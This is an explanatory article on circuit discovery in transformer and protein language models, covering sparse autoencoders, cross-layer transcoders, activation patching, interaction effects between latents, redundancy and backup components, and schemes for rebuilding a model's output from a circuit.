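# Circuits as minimal sets of latent variables: definition, measurement and search

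## Background: latents, ablation and the parts of a transformer

A circuit is a small set of a neural network's internal variables that together produce one behaviour, such as making a verb agree with its subject. The search for circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network computes its outputs. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that engineers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Training produces a very large set of unlabelled numbers. To find a circuit in the trained network, researchers have to decide what counts as a variable and how to test whether a given variable matters to the behaviour.

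### The residual stream

Most work on circuits concerns transformers, the architecture behind language models such as GPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. From then on the model keeps one running vector per token, called the residual stream. Layers do not overwrite this vector. They add to it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write one layer as two additions, which in slightly simplified notation are

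$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}_h(x_{\text{pre}}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}}).$$

Here $x_{\text{pre}}$ is a token's vector as it enters the layer, $\text{attn}_h$ is the output of one attention head, and MLP (for "multi-layer perceptron") is the output of the layer's other main component. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The model then turns these logits into probabilities for the next token.

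Attention heads move information between tokens. For each position, a head computes a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones (its attention pattern), uses these weights to mix what it reads there, and adds the result to the current token's residual stream. An MLP works on one position at a time. It maps the vector linearly into a wider space, applies a simple nonlinear function to each coordinate, and maps the result linearly back to the original size. The coordinates of the wider space are the neurons. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, according to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

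Because every component only adds, the residual stream at any depth equals the embedding plus everything that earlier heads and MLPs have written. A head in layer 2 can write something that nothing uses until layer 9, and it stays in the stream unless some layer in between cancels it. This makes transformers unusually convenient for circuit work: the input to any component is a sum of contributions from earlier components that a researcher can list by name. (Layer normalisation, a rescaling step that the equations leave out, complicates the sum a little. Researchers usually treat its scale as fixed for a given input.)

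### Why single neurons make awkward variables

Neurons seem like the natural variables, since the network already has them and applies its nonlinearity to each one separately. In image models they often work well. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, studied the image classifier InceptionV1 and found neurons that respond to curves at one orientation, with neighbouring neurons covering the other orientations. Another neuron in the same network responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The researchers looked for a subtle property shared by cats and cars, but found only that the neuron responds to both whiskers and shiny bonnets.

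Such neurons are polysemantic, which makes the connections between them hard to trace. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, too many to consider one by one.

The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated it by training a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions and varying how often each feature was absent. When all the features were usually present, the network represented the two most important ones on separate axes and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Superposition causes interference, since reading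 off one feature also picks up a little of its neighbours, but features that are rarely present together rarely interfere. Large models have much more room for superposition than the toy did, because a space of $n$ dimensions holds only $n$ exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$.

Superposition is still a hypothesis in full-sized language models, as Barez and colleagues stress, and polysemantic neurons do not prove it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that perpendicular features also produce polysemantic neurons if their directions lie at an angle to the neuron axes. The dispute has limited bearing on the search for circuits, because on either account the meaningful variables are directions (weighted combinations of neurons) that have to be found.

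### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small auxiliary network that researchers train to find such directions. It takes an activation vector $x$, which is whatever the model computed at one chosen place on one input, and rewrites it. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, give the decomposition as

$$x = \sum_{i} f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \varepsilon(x).$$

Each $v_i$ is a unit-length direction that is fixed after training. The coefficient $f_i(x)$ measures how strongly direction $i$ is present on input $x$, and it is zero for almost every $i$. The offset $b$ is the same vector for every input. The error term $\varepsilon(x)$ is whatever the sum does not reconstruct, and circuit researchers usually include it as an extra variable.

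The variables $f_i$ are the latents. Many papers call them features, and Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) prefer that word in *Circuit Tracing* because it suggests a role in the computation. "Latent" has the advantage of not implying that a person could understand the variable.

The training loss is the squared error between $x$ and its reconstruction, plus a penalty on the sum of the latents' absolute values that pushes most of them to zero. Penalizing the number of active latents would be more direct, but it provides no usable gradient. The penalty on absolute values also shrinks latents that should be large. Newer designs avoid this, for instance by keeping only the $k$ largest latents, or by using JumpReLU, a function that outputs zero below a learned threshold and leaves values above it unchanged.

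SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly, even with large dictionaries. Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-70M, a small open language model, with 64 latents for every dimension of the activation vector, and the error term still accounted for between 1% and 15% of the variance. Even a good fit would not show that the model uses the latents. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. Testing whether the model uses a latent requires intervening on it.

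### Transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

An SAE describes the activations at one place in the network, but not how they affect activations at the next, which a circuit must also describe. A latent just before an MLP affects a latent just after it through thousands of nonlinear neurons, so the strength of the connection depends on the input.

The transcoder gets round this by replacing the MLP itself. It takes the MLP's input, computes a sparse set of latents from it, and uses those latents to predict the MLP's output. The only change from an SAE is in the training target, but the gain is considerable. Each latent now has an encoder vector, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector, which is what it adds to the residual stream. The direct contribution of latent $i$ to a latent $j$ in a later layer, at the same token, is then

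$$z_i \,\big(d_i \cdot e_j\big),$$

where $z_i$ is the activation of the earlier latent, $d_i$ its decoder vector and $e_j$ the encoder vector of the later one. Only $z_i$ depends on the input. The product in brackets comes straight from the weights, and it describes the connection in general. By similar arithmetic, Dunefsky and colleagues worked out which vocabulary tokens most excite one latent in GPT-2 small. The list included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", so the latent apparently detects Eastern European surnames, and they could tell this without running the model on any text.

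Transcoder latents seem no less interpretable than SAE latents. In a blind comparison on a larger Pythia model, the same researchers judged 41 of 50 random transcoder latents interpretable, against 38 of 50 SAE latents. The difference means little with samples this small.

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) goes further and lets a latent contribute to the MLP outputs of its own layer and of every later one. Ameisen and colleagues write the reconstruction of layer $\ell$ as

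$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}, \qquad a^{\ell'} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell'} x^{\ell'}\big).$$

The right-hand equation computes the latents of layer $\ell'$. The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell'}$ multiplies the residual stream $x^{\ell'}$ at that layer, and JumpReLU sets weak responses to zero, which gives the list of latent values $a^{\ell'}$. In the left-hand equation, the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ holds what each latent of layer $\ell'$ writes into the output of layer $\ell$. Summing these contributions from layer 1 to layer $\ell$ gives $\hat{y}^{\ell}$, the estimate of the true MLP output $y^{\ell}$. The sum stops at $\ell$ because later layers cannot influence earlier ones.

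CLTs can make circuits shorter. With one transcoder per layer, a piece of information that persists through six layers may appear as a chain of six repeated latents, whereas a CLT can represent it with one. But the number of decoder matrices in a CLT grows with the square of the depth, so a twelve-layer model needs 78 of them, compared with twelve for ordinary transcoders. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 30 million latents. Because CLTs can get this large, per-layer transcoders remain in use, for example in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026). Both designs leave the original model's attention heads unchanged.

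### Ablation and patching

The basic way to test whether a behaviour depends on a candidate latent is to change the latent's value, let the model recompute everything downstream, and see what happens to the output.

Marks and colleagues illustrate this with a pair of inputs, "The teacher" and "The teachers". After the first a language model should prefer "is", and after the second "are". One number captures the preference:

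$$m = \log P(\text{“are”}) - \log P(\text{“is”}).$$

Suppose $m$ is $-3$ on the clean input, "The teacher", and $+3$ on the corrupted input, "The teachers" (these figures are invented). The researcher runs the model on both inputs and saves every activation.

Noising starts from the clean run and corrupts one part of it. The model processes "The teacher" again, except that the chosen latent takes the value it had on "The teachers". If $m$ rises from $-3$ to $-1$, the latent has an indirect effect of $+2$, and the model needed its original value to keep its full preference for "is". In symbols, for a latent $a$,

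$$\text{IE} = m\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \text{do}(a = a_{\text{patch}})\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}}),$$

where $a_{\text{patch}}$ is the latent's value on the other input and "do" means that the researcher sets it by hand.

In denoising, the model instead processes "The teachers", and the latent takes its value from "The teacher". If $m$ falls from $+3$ to $-2$, restoring that one latent is enough to recover most of the singular behaviour.

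*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) shows that noising and denoising can identify different latents. Suppose a latent C promotes "is" only when latents A and B are both active, as they are on the clean input but not on the corrupted one. Noising either A or B switches C off, so noising finds all three. Denoising A or B alone has no effect because the other still has its corrupted value, so denoising finds only C. If C instead responds when either A or B is active, noising A alone has no effect because B still activates C, while denoising either one restores the behaviour. Real models contain both arrangements. Denoising a late latent can also restore a behaviour by itself, even though the model normally needs several earlier latents to produce it, because the late latent's clean value already reflects all the clean processing before it.

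Ablation in the narrower sense needs no second input. The researcher sets the variable to zero or to its average over some dataset. Zero is an arbitrary choice, because later layers may rely on the variable's usual value as a constant. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found in *Interpretability in the Wild* that zeroing gave noisy results. They used averages instead, which remove what varies across the dataset and keep what stays constant.

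A contrast pair is even more selective. "The teacher" and "The teachers" are both English and both end in a noun that a verb should follow, so a latent that tracks only those facts has the same value in both runs, and swapping it changes nothing. The pair therefore isolates grammatical number, but it misses parts of the model that the behaviour needs and that act the same on both inputs. Experiments in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), on models of up to six billion parameters, showed that changing the metric or the method of corruption can also change which components appear important.

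### A short history of the word "circuit"

Olah and colleagues gave the word "circuit" its current sense in 2020. They defined it as a set of features, often fewer than a dozen, and the weighted connections between them in the original network. Their standard example was the curve detector, which InceptionV1 builds from simpler curve and line detectors in earlier layers. The connecting weights are arranged in the shape of a curve, so a person can read the algorithm directly from them.

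Language models made circuit analysis harder. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" (2021) covered only models with at most two layers and no MLPs, and reported much less success with MLPs. A year later, Wang and colleagues studied a complete model, GPT-2 small, on the narrow task of continuing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their circuit consisted of 26 attention heads in seven groups, some of which detect the repeated name while others copy the remaining one to the output. Its nodes were whole heads instead of features, which the researchers described as coarser. This let them explain a real behaviour from end to end, but heads, like neurons, can serve several unrelated functions.

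From 2024, researchers began using latents as the nodes of circuits. Marks and colleagues built circuits from SAE latents, and Dunefsky and colleagues built them from transcoder latents. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues used CLTs to draw graphs of how latents produce one output on one prompt, a narrower target than a task defined by a whole dataset. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extended transcoder circuits to models that also take images. However, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that circuits built from plain MLP neurons can be sparse too, which reopens the question of which variables a circuit should consist of.

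## What the definition says, term by term

*Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders* (Tsui, Talreja and colleagues, 2026) gives the plainest definition of a circuit as a set of latents: the "latent variables whose joint activity is responsible for a specified model behavior". Tsui and colleagues studied ESM2, a transformer trained on protein sequences with amino acids as tokens, and replaced its MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder.

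Tsui and colleagues credit this definition to Dunefsky and colleagues, but the latter call circuits "interpretable subcomputations responsible for specific model behaviors" and describe the goal of circuit analysis as finding a subgraph of the model's computation that accounts for most of its behaviour on a task. Their algorithm returns latents and attention heads, plus the edges and paths that connect them, each with a score. Tsui and colleagues kept the latents but dropped the connections, the heads and the requirement that a person can interpret the result. Neither definition requires a circuit to be small. Tsui and colleagues introduce minimality separately, as the aim of their search.

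### "A specified model behavior"

A researcher specifies a behaviour by choosing a collection of inputs and a number to compute from the model's output. In most studies, the researcher also chooses a contrast input to go with each clean one. All of these choices affect which latents are in the circuit.

ESM2, the model in the protein study, predicts amino acids and has no output that means "this protein is a kinase". Tsui and colleagues therefore trained a probe, a small separate classifier, to recognise each protein family from the output of the last MLP layer. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of true members that the probe finds with the share of its positive answers that are right. To predict how well mutated proteins function, they used another kind of probe and scored it by the rank correlation between its predictions and laboratory measurements. The behaviour in this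 study therefore depends on the choice of probe as well as on ESM2, and another probe on the same layer could rely on other latents.

Changing the inputs changes the circuit even when the task sounds the same. Marks and colleagues looked for subject-verb agreement circuits in four kinds of sentence that all follow the same grammatical rule. The circuit for agreement across a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers like") overlapped considerably with the one for agreement across a prepositional phrase ("The secretaries near the cars"), but less with the one for simple cases such as "The parents".

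Marks and colleagues found a circuit that Pythia-70M uses to continue numbered lists. It included a layer-3 latent that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing in the circuit fed into that latent. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) kept the inputs and the method but changed the metric from a difference between two logits to the activation of the latent itself. The new circuit showed what feeds into that latent. Latents for particular numbers feed latents for runs of numbers in any order, which feed latents for increasing runs. The new circuit also contained latents that respond to numbered citations, probably because the input texts happened to include many such citations.

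The contrast input matters as much. In the Mary-and-John sentence that Wang and colleagues gave to GPT-2 small, John's name occurs twice. Researchers can corrupt the sentence by exchanging the two names or by using three different names, so that none occurs twice. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) ranks the model's 144 attention heads under each contrast. One of the heads that help to detect the repeated name came second with three different names. With the exchange, it fell out of the top 26, as did the other three heads of its type. The exchanged prompt still contains a repeated name, so a head that detects only the repetition does much the same thing on the original and corrupted prompts. The three-name contrast therefore gives a circuit that explains what the model does because a name is repeated, while the exchange gives one that explains how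 the model chooses between two names when one of them is repeated.

### "Responsible for"

"Responsible" is a causal word, and circuit researchers usually make it precise with the indirect effect. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that dates from 2001, introduces it with a medical example. A drug gives patients headaches, they take aspirin, and the aspirin itself affects the disease. To isolate the effect that passes through the aspirin, imagine withholding the drug but giving each patient as much aspirin as he or she would have taken with it. In symbols,

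$$\text{NIE}(x, x^*; Y) = E\big[Y_{x^*,\, Z_x}\big] - E\big[Y_{x^*}\big].$$

Here $x$ is treatment, $x^*$ is no treatment, $Y$ is the outcome, and $Z$ is the mediator (the aspirin). $Z_x$ is the value the mediator would take under treatment, and $E$ is the average over patients. NIE stands for "natural indirect effect".

This quantity is very hard to measure in patients, because it depends on what the same person would do both with and without the drug, but in a network it can be measured with a few runs. If $x^*$ is the clean prompt, $x$ is the contrast prompt and $Z$ is a latent, Pearl's formula gives the effect of noising that latent. Swapping the prompts gives the effect of denoising it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow a later convention in which noising measures the natural indirect effect and denoising measures the "pure" indirect effect, so two papers can use the same term for opposite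 experiments.

Pearl also lets $Z$ stand for a set of variables, which is the case that matters for circuits. For a set $S$ of latents and a metric $m$, the indirect effect is

$$\text{IE}(S) = m\big(x \mid \text{do}(a_i = a_i' \text{ for every } i \in S)\big) - m(x),$$

where $a_i'$ is the value of latent $i$ on the other input. Every latent in $S$ takes its new value, even one that lies downstream of another member, and everything outside $S$ recomputes as usual. The result is a single number for the whole set, with no indication of which members matter.

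Mediation is a stronger claim than correlation. Tsui and colleagues found a latent in ESM2 that activates on a three-amino-acid motif common to protein kinases. That makes it a good candidate for the kinase circuit, but a latent can respond to the motif without the classifier depending on it. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) shows how to test for mediation. The researchers had found SAE latents that recur across several tasks in which a language model has to pick up a pattern from its prompt. Because recurrence shows only an association, they then set these latents to zero, leaving the SAE's reconstruction error in place. In one task, zeroing nine latents cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Zeroing nine others with similar frequency and strength of activation left it at 93.6% on average. This control is needed because zeroing any nine similarly active latents might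 have lowered accuracy.

"Responsible" is still ambiguous as a causal term. It could mean that the behaviour disappears without the set, or that the set can produce the behaviour when every other latent in the pool is switched off. Tsui and colleagues tested the second meaning by adding latents to an empty circuit until the probe recovered at least 70% of its original score, or as much as it could with all the latents. This test doesn't show whether ESM2 would lose the behaviour without those latents.

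### "Joint activity"

A small invented example shows why the word "joint" is needed. Suppose that three latents determine an output $y$ by

$$y = 0.6\,\max(a, b) + 0.4\,c,$$

and that all three equal 1 in the clean run and 0 when a researcher ablates them. There are eight possible sets.

| Set of latents | $y$ if only these stay at 1 | Loss in $y$ if only these go to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
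| a | 0.6 | 0 |
| b | 0.6 | 0 |
| c | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| a, b | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| a, c | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| b, c | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| a, b, c | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Removing either a or b alone changes nothing, because the other keeps the maximum at 1. Removing both lowers the output by 0.6, and adding either one to the empty set raises it by 0.6. A researcher who scores latents by removing them one at a time would therefore discard both a and b, even though together they produce more than half of the output. If the researcher instead added them one at a time, each would score 0.6, and the researcher would expect 1.2 from the pair.

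The example also shows how the two meanings of "responsible" differ. The sets {a, c} and {b, c} each produce the full output alone, and neither does so if a member is removed. But removing {a, c} from the complete system lowers the output by only 0.4.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a general version of this bookkeeping. If $L(S)$ is the loss from ablating a set $S$, then

$$L(S) = \sum_{i \in S} L(\{i\}) \;+ \sum_{T \subseteq S,\; |T| \ge 2} I(T),$$

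where $I(T)$ is the interaction of the latents in $T$, the part of their joint effect that no smaller group accounts for. For a and b the single losses are zero and the interaction is the whole 0.6. If the researcher adds latents instead of removing them, the single gains are 0.6 each, the joint gain is 0.6, and the interaction is $-0.6$. The same pair therefore looks synergistic or redundant depending on the direction of the experiment. Nor can anyone measure all the terms in a circuit of realistic size, since a set of 150 latents has more than $10^{45}$ of them.

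GPT-2 small contains heads that follow the pattern of latent a. The circuit that completes the Mary-and-John sentence includes name-mover heads, which copy the answer to the output. Restoring one of these heads in a corrupted run raised the preference for the right name by 2.58 logits, the largest gain from any head in the model. Corrupting the same head in a clean run lowered the preference by only 0.29. Heads involved in detecting repeated names show the opposite pattern. All nine rank among the 26 most important heads under noising, but only one does under denoising, because their signal is useless unless the heads that read it are also working.

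Single scores are more reliable for some contrasts than for others. The interaction between a component and the rest of the model is small when the two prompts produce similar activations, and zero when the later layers respond linearly to the change. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the noising and denoising rankings of GPT-2 small's heads. For subject-verb agreement, where the prompts differ in one word, the rank correlation was 0.996. For the three-name contrast it was 0.509, and in the larger GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. They also examined 129 small programs that researchers had compiled into transformers as benchmarks with known answers. In 99 of them the interactions were practically zero throughout, so a high score on such a benchmark is little evidence that a search method can handle interactions.

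Most of these measurements concern attention heads, but latents also interact. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) describes a cross-layer transcoder latent in Llama-3.2-1B that responds to words starting with J. Standard pruning by magnitude would have discarded it. The latent had positive synergy (+0.156) with a later latent for given names and negative synergy ($-0.375$) with a latent specific to "Jacob", which presumably carries much of the same evidence.

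*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports the effects of ablating pairs of SAE latents from the same pathway in a model of single-cell biology. In all 20 pairs, ablating both latents had less effect than the sum of the separate ablations, and the median ratio of the joint effect to that sum was 0.74. The paper interprets this as redundancy, which may be right if the latents affect overlapping targets downstream. But the three-latent example is a reason for caution, because ablating interchangeable latents such as a and b together does more damage than the sum of ablating each alone. Two latents in series would also give a joint loss below the sum, since ablating the second does no further harm once ablating the first has broken the chain.

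### Logic gates in circuits

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, sort such interactions into three kinds of gate. Each gate has one receiving node and several senders:

- In an AND gate, the receiver affects the output only if every sender is present.
- In an OR gate, any one sender is enough.
- In an ADDER gate, each sender contributes a share, and the receiver's effect shrinks with each one removed.

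In the three-latent example, a and b form an OR gate, whose result joins c in an ADDER gate.

Heimersheim and Nanda showed that noising one sender at a time misses OR gates, and denoising one at a time misses AND gates. Both methods find the senders of an ADDER gate, because each sender contributes part of the output. Chen and colleagues therefore run both and compare the circuits. They label a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. In the example, noising finds c and denoising finds all three latents, so the procedure correctly labels a and b as OR and c as ADDER.

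To test the labels on GPT-2 small, they removed one or two connections into the same receiver and measured the change in the model's output probabilities. In AND gates, a second removal added little to the effect of the first. In OR gates, one removal had little effect. In ADDER gates, two removals changed the probabilities much more than one did. The labels also matched earlier findings about the heads on the name task. OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, while AND gates typically joined heads with different functions.

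The remedy is to search with noising and denoising together. The circuits found this way reproduced the model's output about as well as noising-only circuits with the same number of connections. Removing them impaired the model's performance more, as one would expect if noising had been missing parts of the OR gates.

The labels are less certain than the logic behind them because they depend on matching the sizes of the two circuits. If the noising circuit is much larger, some ADDER connections will look like AND connections. The proportions also vary with the search method, from roughly equal numbers of each type to a large majority of ADDERs, so they cannot reflect GPT-2 alone. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that their comparison cannot capture some gates, such as XOR (one sender or the other, but not both).

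GPT-2 small contains relationships that fit none of the three gates. In an AND, OR or ADDER gate, a sender may become more or less useful as the others change, but its effect never changes sign. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found heads whose effect does. The heads outside the 26-head name circuit help the model while the circuit is intact, and ablating them lowers performance by 1.44 logits. Once the circuit is ablated, the same heads push toward the wrong name, and ablating them raises performance by 1.08 logits. As a result, ablating all 144 heads does less damage (3.68 logits) than ablating only the 26 in the circuit (about 4.8). One head inside the circuit also normally pushes against the right answer, but pushes toward it once the name-mover heads are removed.

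### Redundant causes and broken chains

Philosophers had already met the same difficulties in defining causation. Mueller points out that activation patching relies on the counterfactual theory of causation, in which an event is a cause if the effect would not have happened without it. In a well-known problem for this theory, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment, and either rock is enough to break it. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so under the theory neither throw is a cause. This is called overdetermination, and latents a and b are an example of it.

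Mueller argues mainly about what could go wrong, and concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, where parallel causes usually add up, so that each one's effect can be detected. The OR gates that Chen and colleagues later reported in GPT-2 small are close to an example, but their test does not show whether both senders were contributing in the intact model.

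In preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first, but Billy's would have hit if hers had not. GPT-2 small has similar backups. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the model's three main name-mover heads. Its preference for the right name, normally 2.57, changed by only 0.28 because eight backup heads largely took over. Removing the main and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the individual removals added up to.

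*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) reports that noising gives the backup heads a higher score (0.74) than the primary ones (0.14). Mueller had expected ordinary ablation to do better, finding the primary cause and missing only the backup.

Combining noising with denoising does not solve preemption in its pure form. Suppose latent b is 0 in the clean run and switches on only when a fails. Noising b then has no effect, and denoising b restores its clean value of 0. Gong and colleagues prove that such a backup can match an irrelevant unit in its activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it alone. They instead ablate each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once with the primary heads already removed, and rank candidates by how much the effect grows. This ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared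 with 67% for the best score from the intact model. When they removed other groups of three heads that did similar damage, the figure dropped to about 40%, so the method was not just responding to a weakened model. The method requires the primary heads to be known in advance.

*Slaying the Hydra* instead holds chosen downstream components at their pre-intervention values, so that they cannot compensate. In the bottle story, this means stipulating that Billy's rock misses, so Suzy's throw makes a difference again. With this correction, the primary heads scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. Since researchers rarely know which components to hold fixed, the method averages over many choices.

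Mueller's proposals for handling redundancy are broader. One is to search over sets of components, at least greedily, since testing every combination is infeasible. Another is to force inactive components to high values as well as ablating active ones. This would expose a dormant backup, but it risks including latents that could produce the behaviour and never do.

The other problem in Mueller's paper is that causal dependence is not always transitive. Suppose a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. The same can happen with latents. Suppose latent A is the boulder, latent B is the ducking and copies A, and the output, $1 - A + B$, is survival. With A at 1, the output is $1 - 1 + 1 = 1$. With A at 0, B is also 0 and the output is still 1. But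 ablating B while A is 1 lowers the output to 0. B therefore has an effect of 1 on the output and A has none, although only A activates B.

Dependence does carry through if B lies on every path from A to the output and some value of A can produce each value of B. Mueller sees no reason to expect such bottlenecks at the level of single latents, because networks have so many routes around them. A search that ranks latents by their effect on the output, as Tsui and colleagues' does, would therefore leave A out. Mueller recommends keeping some latents that affect only other members of the circuit, which is how the Pythia-70M circuit came to include the number detectors that affect its succession latent. Keeping all such latents would make the circuit unreadable, so Mueller's advice is conditional on using varied inputs and checking the circuit on held-out data that differ in known ways, to filter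 out latents that matter only to a few examples.

### A set or a graph

The opening post of a short forum exchange titled *What is a circuit?* gives two answers: the standard one, a subgraph that implements a computation, and an alternative, a sequence of operations on features. A set of latents differs from both because it lists the variables but leaves out the operations.

Tsui and colleagues draw edges only to visualise a circuit, not to select or score it. For a given protein, they take the five most active latents in each layer and connect them, weighting each edge by the earlier latent's activation multiplied by its local influence on the later one. Marks and colleagues include edges in the circuit. They estimate the indirect effect of every latent and every connection, and apply one threshold to latents and another to connections.

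The edges can hold most of the explanation. For agreement across a relative clause, Marks and colleagues examined a graph of 86 nodes and found two routes through Pythia-70M. In one, latents that detect the number of the main subject directly promote matching verb forms. In the other, latents that detect the boundary of the clause help to carry the number information past it, to the place where the verb comes. A list of the same 86 nodes would not separate the two routes. (The graph is a partial account in any case. They kept it small enough to read, and it recovered only about a fifth of the model's performance.)

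A set is also compatible with more than one computation. If a minimum replaces the maximum in the three-latent example, the empty set still gives 0 and the full set still gives 1, but a and b are now both necessary, whereas before either could replace the other. Scoring only the whole set doesn't distinguish the two systems, so a researcher would also have to score its subsets or look at the connections.

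Testing a connection takes a finer intervention than testing a latent, because ablating a latent cuts every path that runs through it. Suppose latent Z affects the output both directly and through another latent, W. Setting Z to a single value can't isolate the route through W. Pearl instead gives W the new value of Z while the output continues to receive the old one, so any change in the output must have come through W. Pearl calls this change a path-specific effect and defines it for a chosen set of edges rather than variables.

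The reasons for defining a circuit as a set of latents, without the connections between them, are mainly practical. The protein-family circuits that Tsui and colleagues found contain 150 latents on average, so including connections would mean estimating up to 11,175 of them. Tsui and colleagues also fix the attention outputs at their values from the original model, so their circuits leave out how information moves from one amino acid to another.

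The definition also doesn't cover inputs outside the chosen distribution. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a latent for Polish surnames that, on one input, activates a later latent. Patching on that input does not show whether English surnames would also activate the later latent, or whether Polish surnames might sometimes fail to. These questions are about the connection between the two latents, and transcoders let researchers begin to answer them from the weights.

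## How the output is rebuilt from a circuit

A researcher has to run a circuit to score it, but a set of latents cannot run by itself. The rest of the network has to supply the activations that the latents encode, move information between tokens, and turn the result into a prediction. A circuit's score therefore depends partly on how the researcher runs the rest of the network.

Most studies replace only the MLPs with latents. The attention heads can then run again on the rebuilt residual stream, or keep what they computed in the original run. The researcher can also drop the reconstruction error, or keep it as an uninterpreted variable called an error node. These choices give at least five schemes:

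| Scheme | MLPs | Attention | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Latents, encoded from the original activations | Not run again | Dropped |
| Sequential | Latents, encoded from the rebuilt activations | Original outputs | Dropped |
| Full replacement | Latents, encoded from the rebuilt activations | Run again | Dropped |
| Local replacement model | Latents, encoded from the rebuilt activations | Original attention patterns | Added back as a constant |
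| SAE latents with error nodes | Original MLPs | Run again | Kept as nodes that a circuit may include |

### Direct, sequential and full replacement

Tsui and colleagues describe the first three schemes. They wanted to rebuild the output of ESM2's last MLP because their probes make predictions from it.

The direct scheme begins with a normal run of ESM2, from which the researcher saves the residual stream just before each MLP. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) encodes each saved vector into latents. The researcher then sets every latent outside the circuit to zero and adds up what the others contribute to the last layer, $L$:

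$$\hat{y}^{L} = b + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell \to L}\, a_S^{\ell}.$$

Here $a_S^{\ell}$ is the list of latent values at layer $\ell$ after this step, $S$ is the circuit and $b$ is a constant offset.

Errors cannot build up in this scheme, because every encoder receives a true activation. This also helps the circuit a lot, since a latent in layer 5 keeps its original value even if the circuit leaves out all the earlier latents that normally activate it. The earlier latents are counted only for what they add directly to the last MLP output, not for their effects through other latents.

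The direct scheme cannot be used with per-layer transcoders, because their latents contribute only to their own layer. The sum above then has only the term for layer $L$, whose latents are computed from the true activation at that layer. Removing a latent from any earlier layer does not change the output, so every earlier latent would seem irrelevant.

The sequential scheme works for both kinds of transcoder. It goes through the network in order:

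1. Take the embeddings and add the original attention output of the first layer. This gives the true input to the first MLP.
2. Encode that vector, set the latents outside the circuit to zero, and decode the rest into an estimate of the MLP's output.
3. Add the estimate to the residual stream, which now differs from the original.
4. Add the original attention output of the second layer, encode the result, and continue in the same way to the last layer.

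Full replacement follows the same steps, except that the attention heads run again on the rebuilt stream. If $x_{\text{pre}}^{\ell}$ is the original stream entering layer $\ell$, $\hat{x}_{\text{pre}}^{\ell}$ is the rebuilt one, and $h$ is the function that an attention head computes, then the vector that the transcoder encodes at that layer is

$$\hat{x}^{\ell}_{\text{seq}} = \hat{x}_{\text{pre}}^{\ell} + \sum_h h\big(x_{\text{pre}}^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{x}^{\ell}_{\text{full}} = \hat{x}_{\text{pre}}^{\ell} + \sum_h h\big(\hat{x}_{\text{pre}}^{\ell}\big).$$

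From the second layer on, both schemes give the encoder a slightly wrong input, and the encoder can turn a small error into a large one. The CLT for ESM2 keeps only the 16 largest latents in each layer. Suppose the sixteenth has a value of 0.50 and the seventeenth 0.49. An error of 0.02 can then replace one latent with an unrelated one, which makes the next layer's input worse. Ameisen and colleagues add that CLTs are trained only on activations from the original model, so rebuilt activations are unlike anything in the training data.

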